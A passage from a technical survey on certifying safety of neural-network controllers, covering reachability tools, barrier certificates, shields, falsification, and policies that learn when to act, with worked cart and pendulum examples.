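The calculations have since become much faster. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) run Taylor models on a graphics processor and combine them with CROWN, a method that finds linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output. Their tool calculated the reachable sets in 0.14 seconds for one drone with 12 state variables, and in 0.20 seconds for six linked drones with 72 variables over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The sets for the six drones were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs.

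The tool can also calculate how the size of a reachable set changes with the network's weights, so training can penalise controllers with large sets. In Shen and Chou's experiments, this made the sets much tighter and reduced performance only slightly.

Long runs remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended their continuous-time drone tests to as much as five times the original length, 42% of the calculations ended with sets of infinite size. Splitting the starting sets into smaller pieces reduced this to 24%.

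More frequent decisions also make verification harder, because every control step adds approximation error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that earlier methods could prove only a smaller region safe at higher control rates, although faster control usually performs better. They instead analyse a controller that acts continuously. In each small region of states, they replace the network with a linear function plus a bounded error, then check that the tube stays within the region where this approximation is valid. If it doesn't, they enlarge the region and try again.

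### Proofs that cover only the samples

A proof can cover infinitely many states and still say nothing about the time between samples. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, deal with obstacles that appear after a controller is in use. Their proofs rely on a *barrier certificate*, a function h that must meet three conditions:

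- h ≥ 0 at every starting state
- h < 0 at every unsafe state
- next h ≥ λh from every safe state, for some λ between 0 and 1

The third condition is the earlier check on the predicted next sample, without its margin. When a new obstacle invalidates the certificate, the method repairs it only near the obstacle, and changes the policy there too if necessary. This local repair succeeded with all five new obstacles in each of four test systems, while retraining everything failed in most cases.

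These proofs use a discrete-time model, so the safety theorem covers only the states at the time steps. For the cart with its limit at 0.1 metres, h = 0.1 − x and λ = 0 meet all three conditions, because the policy always brings the next position to zero. The certificate is valid even though the cart crosses the limit during the first step.

Lv and colleagues test the conditions on a grid of states and add a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. A second margin for the time between samples, like those in the previous section, would extend the proof to continuous time.

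Shen and Chou's software can do the analysis in continuous or discrete time. The continuous-time version, for neural controllers, encloses the motion during each control step. Their motion planner uses the discrete-time version, which calculates sets only at the planning steps.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) includes the motion between samples in its definition of safety. A controller is certified safe only if its tubes avoid the unsafe set. When the proof fails, the algorithm searches for different actions, going back to earlier steps if the last one leaves no safe choice. It accepts an action only if the tube avoids the unsafe set and the end set avoids states already found to have no escape.

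On a car-following task, the algorithm repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. Given only the definition of a collision, it took about 19 seconds per controller. Two further problems came at least partly from the annual ARCH competition, in which developers test verification tools on shared problems. On one of these, a spacecraft docking task, the algorithm proved all three controllers safe up to the moment of docking.

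### How shields define a safe run

A *shield* is a table of permitted actions that prevents a learner from choosing an unsafe one. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a program constructs this table by dividing the state space into small cells. For each cell and action, it works out which cells the system could be in at the next decision. It removes the unsafe cells, then repeatedly removes any cell from which every action might lead to a removed cell, until there are no more to remove. The shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell.

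Brorholt and colleagues study *hybrid* systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden changes, such as the bounce of a ball. They define a run as safe if its state is safe at every decision. To find the possible next cells, their algorithm simulates several starting points in a cell for a full control step, but records only the cell in which each simulation ends. The simulator calculates the path in between, but the algorithm does not check it.

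One of their examples is a voltage converter whose output must stay within half a volt of 15 volts. Under this definition, a run would count as safe even if the voltage left that range and returned between two decisions.

The follow-up tool, described in *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), uses the same definition of a safe run. It simulates until the controller's next choice and records the state at that moment. However, the designer can build the model so that this state shows an earlier failure. In the paper's example of a ball that a player must keep bouncing, the model switches to a state called "Stop" when the ball comes to rest. If a model cannot leave such a failure state, any failure during the step is still present at the next decision. A designer could give the cart's model a failure state that it enters when the cart crosses the line and never leaves.

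Because the algorithm tests only some starting points in each cell, it can also miss possible next cells. In the 2023 experiments, one shield for the ball, built from two test points per dimension, allowed an unsafe run. With smaller cells and four points per dimension, the program built a shield in 19 minutes, and a player choosing random actions under it had no failures in a million runs. A shield computed from sets guaranteed to contain every possible next state took 41 hours to build. It is safe by construction, but only under the same definition of a safe run.

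### Searching for a violation

When a proof fails, the engineer needs to know whether the controller is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose. *Falsification* can sometimes answer this. An optimisation program varies the starting state and the disturbances, simulates each run, and looks for the run with the lowest h. One violation shows that the model is unsafe, but as Clavière and colleagues point out, a search that finds none does not prove safety.

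If the program scores each run only at the samples, every run of the swinging cart gets the same score after the first sample, so the search has nothing to improve. When the program also checks between samples, the search quickly finds the 28-centimetre excursion.

Suppose the limit is 0.3 metres and the tool that ignores dependencies calculates a tube reaching 0.35. The search would find no violation, and the engineer would need a tighter enclosure to settle the question. Kresse and colleagues had a similar result with a simulated car. The original controller was safe in 1,000 test runs, but the tubes showed a possible violation after three steps. After the algorithm changed the action in 39 cells, the proof succeeded. Test runs almost never visited several of the changed regions, so the original problem may have been a rare failure or a loose enclosure.

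### Temporal logic on samples

Safety requirements can be more complicated than "h ≥ 0 at all times". *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements with time limits, such as "whenever the cart passes 0.2 metres, it must return within half a second". A program can check such a formula on a recorded run and calculate its *robustness*, which measures how far the signal can change before the formula becomes false. For "always h ≥ 0", the robustness is the lowest value of h.

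*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) studies when checking the samples is enough, using a closely related logic. The continuous signal satisfies the formula if the samples satisfy it robustly enough and the signal cannot change too much between them.

The earlier bound from the speed limit L guarantees "always h ≥ 0" if h ≥ LT/2 at every sample. The swinging cart's speed never exceeds 1.12 metres per second, so with T = 1 the samples need a margin of 0.56 metres. With the limit at 0.3 metres, their margin is only 0.3 metres. The sampled check therefore cannot prove that the cart is safe, although the tube does.

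Time limits need an allowance too. Suppose the cart must never be more than 2 seconds away from its next arrival at a charging point. If the program checks this only at samples 0.2 seconds apart, it should require the cart to arrive within 1.8 seconds of each sample. The 2-second limit then also holds between samples, because the next sample is less than 0.2 seconds away and the cart arrives at most 1.8 seconds after that sample.

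### What a proof still assumes

Each of these proofs is about a model. In the ACAS Xu analysis, the other aircraft never turns, both keep a constant speed, and the drone's turn rate changes instantly. Clavière and colleagues do allow for computing time by having each command take effect one control step after the sample it is based on.

Cameras are particularly hard to model because nobody can list all the images they might produce. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analyse a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. To model the camera, they use a second neural network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof covers only images that this network can generate.

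The proof also assumes a bound on disturbances, so it does not cover a gust stronger than that bound. When a trained network models the machine's motion, as in some of Shen and Chou's experiments, the guarantee applies to the network's predictions. To cover the real machine, the engineer has to measure how far its motion departs from those predictions and enlarge the sets to include the difference.

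Small timing errors can matter as much. The proof for the swinging cart assumes that each control step lasts exactly 1 second. If each step lasts 1.01 seconds, the swing grows by about 4% per step instead of repeating, so the fastest carts pass the 0.3-metre limit within a few steps. A motor that is 1% stronger than in the model has almost the same effect. An engineer can include a range of step lengths and motor strengths in the analysis, which makes the sets larger. For this cart, the proof for all time would then fail, as it should, because the cart can pass the limit under these errors.

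## Can a controller learn when to look next?

Most of the methods so far fix the length of the control step in advance. But a cart may need a new decision every 0.02 seconds when it is 10 centimetres from the line, and it does not need one that often when it is 10 metres away. A policy can allow for this by choosing both an action and the time τ for which to hold it at each sample.

### Decisions of different lengths

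An ordinary Markov decision process counts steps, so a short hold and a long one look the same. A *semi-Markov decision process* adds the duration. If the policy holds action a for τ seconds, starting in state s, it earns

R = ∫ e^(−βt) r(s(t), a) dt − c, with t from 0 to τ,

where c is an optional charge for each decision. The value of the choice is the expected value of

R + e^(−βτ) V(s′).

The discount on the next state's value V(s′) depends on τ because later rewards should count for less, regardless of how many decisions come before them. Suppose the controller earns a reward of 1 at each of the simulator's basic time steps, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. The discounted total is 10, however long each action is held. If the program mistakenly discounted V(s′) by 0.9 once per decision, holding every action for four steps would appear to earn 34.4, and the policy would learn to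 hold actions longer even though this doesn't increase the true total.

If c is zero, frequent decisions carry no penalty, so the policy gains nothing by waiting. *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore either penalises each decision or caps the number. The controller reads the state only when it makes a decision. With a penalty of 0.1 per decision, a policy that swings up a pendulum and balances it made 24 decisions instead of 200. It held full torque for long stretches on the way up and decided more often at the top.

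The same idea works on real robots. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot's policy to choose how many 0.02-second steps to hold each action. The policy made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps and earned slightly more reward than one that decided at every step. It decided 16.7 times a second while the robot stood still, rising to 50 times a second after a push. In simulation, a policy with a fixed rate of 20 decisions a second earned a similar average reward, but its results varied about 12 times as much between training runs.

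Sukhija and colleagues note that their method has no explicit safety constraint and that the robot cannot respond to a push until the current hold ends. The longest hold they allowed was 0.08 to 0.2 seconds on the walking robot, depending on the version, and up to 0.33 seconds on a small car.

### Predicting the right moment or watching for it

Control engineers distinguish two ways of timing decisions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Synthesis of Self-Triggered Sampling Strategies* (de Ruijter, 2022) defines both. In *event-triggered control*, a monitor watches the state and triggers a new action when some condition is met, such as the cart coming within 50 centimetres of the line. In *self-triggered control*, the controller uses the latest sample and a model to predict when the condition will be met, and takes no further sample until then.

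A monitor detects a gust of wind that no model predicted. But continuous monitoring needs special hardware, and a badly designed condition can trigger infinitely many actions in a finite time. Checking the condition at regular intervals avoids both problems, but the monitor can miss events between checks. Self-triggered control leaves the sensors and the network free during the hold, but depends on a correct prediction. The two learned methods above are self-triggered, but they learn the waiting time from rewards instead of calculating it from a condition.

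Both approaches have versions designed for safety. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) derives a trigger that keeps the system safe and guarantees a minimum time between events. Bahati and colleagues also analyse an event-triggered version of their modified barrier controller. *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) aims to guarantee safety while the controller holds its input.

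### Repeating an action within a region

Safe Action Repetition, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an early learned method that works like event-triggered control. Earlier policies chose how many times to repeat an action and could not stop partway. In Safe Action Repetition, the policy outputs an action and a radius d. The program repeats the action as long as

distance between the current state and the state at the last decision ≤ d.

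The distance is the average difference across the state's coordinates, which are first scaled to make them comparable. The program checks this distance at every basic time step, so a push that moves the robot out of the region ends the repetition early.

Park and colleagues tested Safe Action Repetition on eight simulated tasks with basic time steps from 0.05 down to 0.0005 seconds. It mostly kept its performance at the short steps, where ordinary policy-gradient algorithms failed for the reasons given earlier. At the shortest steps, it needed about 17.6 times fewer decisions than the deep-learning version of advantage updating. On most tasks with random pushes or noisy actions, it also outperformed a policy that chose how long to repeat each action. When balancing a pendulum, it learned to choose large regions at low speed and small ones at high speed.

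"Safe" here means only that the state is still close to where the policy chose the action, so the region can include a hazard. If the cart is 5 centimetres from the line and the region extends 10 centimetres in each direction, the cart can go 5 centimetres over the line before the repetition ends. The experiments measured reward and did not count such violations.

### Learning when to act, with a backup

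Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, add a safety check to a policy that chooses its own timing. The task is to keep a system balanced near a known resting state. At each sample, the policy chooses an action and one of eight holding times, from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds for the other systems. The program then predicts the tilt angle q at the next sample:

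predicted q = q + τ × (rate of change of q) + τ²/2 × (acceleration of q).

If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), the program discards the policy's choice and applies a backup controller for the shortest holding time. The backup is a standard linear controller calculated from a simplified model. The reward favours stability and long intervals, and penalises the policy whenever the backup takes over.

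The baseline is a classical self-triggered controller, which waits as long as its model predicts that the system will keep settling at a set rate. Each test run lasted 50 seconds. The table gives root-mean-square deviations, calculated from the totals that Haroon and colleagues report.

| System | Mean interval, classical | Mean interval, learned | Deviation, classical | Deviation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
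| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.397 s | 0.2° | 4.9° |
| Pole on a cart | 0.212 s | 0.317 s | 0.9 cm | 23 cm |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.080 s | 0.290 s | 2.3 cm | 37 cm |

The learned policies communicated much less often, but the systems strayed about 16 to 25 times as far from their targets. Much of this extra deviation is avoidable. The policies in the table chose from a fixed list of actions. With SAC, which chooses from a continuous range, one pendulum policy had a mean interval of 0.36 seconds and deviated by only 0.4 degrees. A drone policy with an interval of 0.19 seconds, still more than twice the classical interval, deviated by about 3 centimetres.

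Haroon and colleagues conclude that adaptive timing is what makes long intervals safe, because the linear controller becomes unstable on all three systems when it acts at the learned policy's average rate. However, that controller was designed for continuous operation. When they trained a policy to choose only the action, at a fixed interval, it nearly matched the adaptive one on the pole, the two-dimensional drone and a more realistic drone with 12 state variables. It failed only on the pendulum, where the backup took over at about 81% of decisions. The adaptive policies for the pendulum and the pole had mean intervals within 1% of the longest allowed, so they hardly varied their timing.

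The saving also shrinks when an outside force disturbs the pendulum. Under a constant torque of a quarter of the motor's maximum, the backup took over at 89% of decisions and the mean interval fell to 0.08 seconds.

### What the check covers

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that a function V, which measures how far the system is from rest, does not increase from one sample to the next. The guarantee applies to the backup controller, at the shortest holding time, in the simplified linear model. It does not cover the motion between samples or the long holds that the learned policy chooses. Haroon and colleagues also note that V can decrease while the tilt grows past the threshold. For the 12-variable drone, the condition for the guarantee fails even at the shortest holding time, although the backup never had to take over in their tests.

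The only check on the learned policy's own action is therefore the predicted tilt at the next sample. For the cart, the prediction formula is exactly the one-step map. The path x(t) = t − t² would pass this check, even though it goes 25 centimetres over the line before returning to where it started.

The pendulum shows a second problem. The formula assumes constant acceleration, but gravity pulls harder on a pendulum as it tilts. Suppose it is tilted by 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) and falling outwards at 0.75 radians per second, and the policy applies full opposing torque for 0.4 seconds. In the paper's model, the acceleration is 15 sin q − 6, or about −3.75 radians per second squared at the start. The predicted tilt is

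0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.08 × 3.75 = 0.15 radians,

which just passes the check. Solving the equation of motion instead gives a peak of nearly 14 degrees during the hold and about 12.5 degrees at the next sample. The trained policy may never get into this state, but the check would not stop it from making this choice there. The paper lists zero violations of the threshold "by construction", which the check alone cannot guarantee.

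As with a fixed control step, the remedy is to also check the motion during the hold, either at many instants or with a reachable tube. The prediction must also use the full equation of motion.

### Paying a policy to look less often

Penalizing each decision favors longer intervals between samples, during which violations can go undetected. Under the acceleration bound, holding an action eight times as long allows a violation 64 times as deep between two safe samples.

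A policy that controls its own timing can also avoid a penalty without changing how the cart moves. Suppose a hazard covers the track from 0.45 to 0.55 metres, and the cart is at 0.3 metres, coasting towards it at 1 metre per second. If the policy waits 0.2 seconds, the next sample is at 0.5 metres, inside the hazard, and brings a penalty. If it waits 0.3 seconds, the next sample is at 0.6 metres, past the hazard. The cart crosses the hazard either way, but the longer wait avoids the penalty and requires fewer decisions. With a fixed control step, the policy would have to speed the cart up or slow it down to avoid the penalty.

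The safety cost must therefore cover the whole hold, as the reward R already does. Sukhija and colleagues sum the reward over every basic step of a hold, so a penalty in that reward would apply to an unsafe state at any of those steps. By contrast, the stability reward in *Learning When to Act* depends only on the states at decision times.

If every control step that contains a violation adds a fixed cost, the total cost depends on the length of the steps, as shown earlier, so a policy that sets its own timing can lower the total by holding its actions longer. Basing the cost on time spent in violation removes this incentive.

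Treven and colleagues assume that the controller receives the integrated reward at each decision. A simulator can provide this, but a doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure only at appointments cannot. In such cases, a model has to limit the waiting time.

### How long is it safe to wait?

If the cart is a distance d from the line and can approach it at no more than v metres per second, it cannot reach the line in less than

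τ = d/v.

If a safety function has a current value of h and falls at a rate of at most L, the controller can safely wait for a time of h/L before looking again. At a distance of 1 metre and a top speed of 2 metres per second, the cart can wait 0.5 seconds.

This rule only prevents a violation during the wait. After 0.5 seconds the cart could be at the line and still moving at 2 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so the controller must make its next decision while that distance is still available:

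τ = (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 seconds.

If the boundary is a person walking towards the cart at 1 metre per second, the closing speed is 3 metres per second. The person covers another 0.5 metres in the 0.5 seconds the cart takes to stop. The cart now needs to keep the full metre in reserve, so it must start braking at once.

As the cart gets closer, the safe waiting time shrinks towards zero, but hardware has a minimum hold time. If that minimum is 0.05 seconds, a cart approaching at 2 metres per second needs a margin of 10 centimetres on top of its stopping distance. The controller in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) uses such a margin. It keeps h above a positive value at the samples, with a set probability, and calculates how long it can wait before h could reach zero.

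Such a calculation needs a known limit on the motion. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that if the system's natural motion is completely unknown, no policy can guarantee safety from a single sample, even if it knows exactly how its actions affect the system. Learning the waiting time does not remove this requirement, but a designer can use the calculated time as a deadline and let the policy choose any shorter wait.

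Learning can still help when there is a deadline, because waiting as long as possible each time does not always give the longest average wait. An early correction may leave the system in a state that allows several long waits afterwards. De Ruijter trained neural networks to find such timings for linear systems. The networks matched an existing search method on small systems and gave good results on systems too complex for that method. The deadlines in that work protect stability, but a deadline based on h would work the same way.
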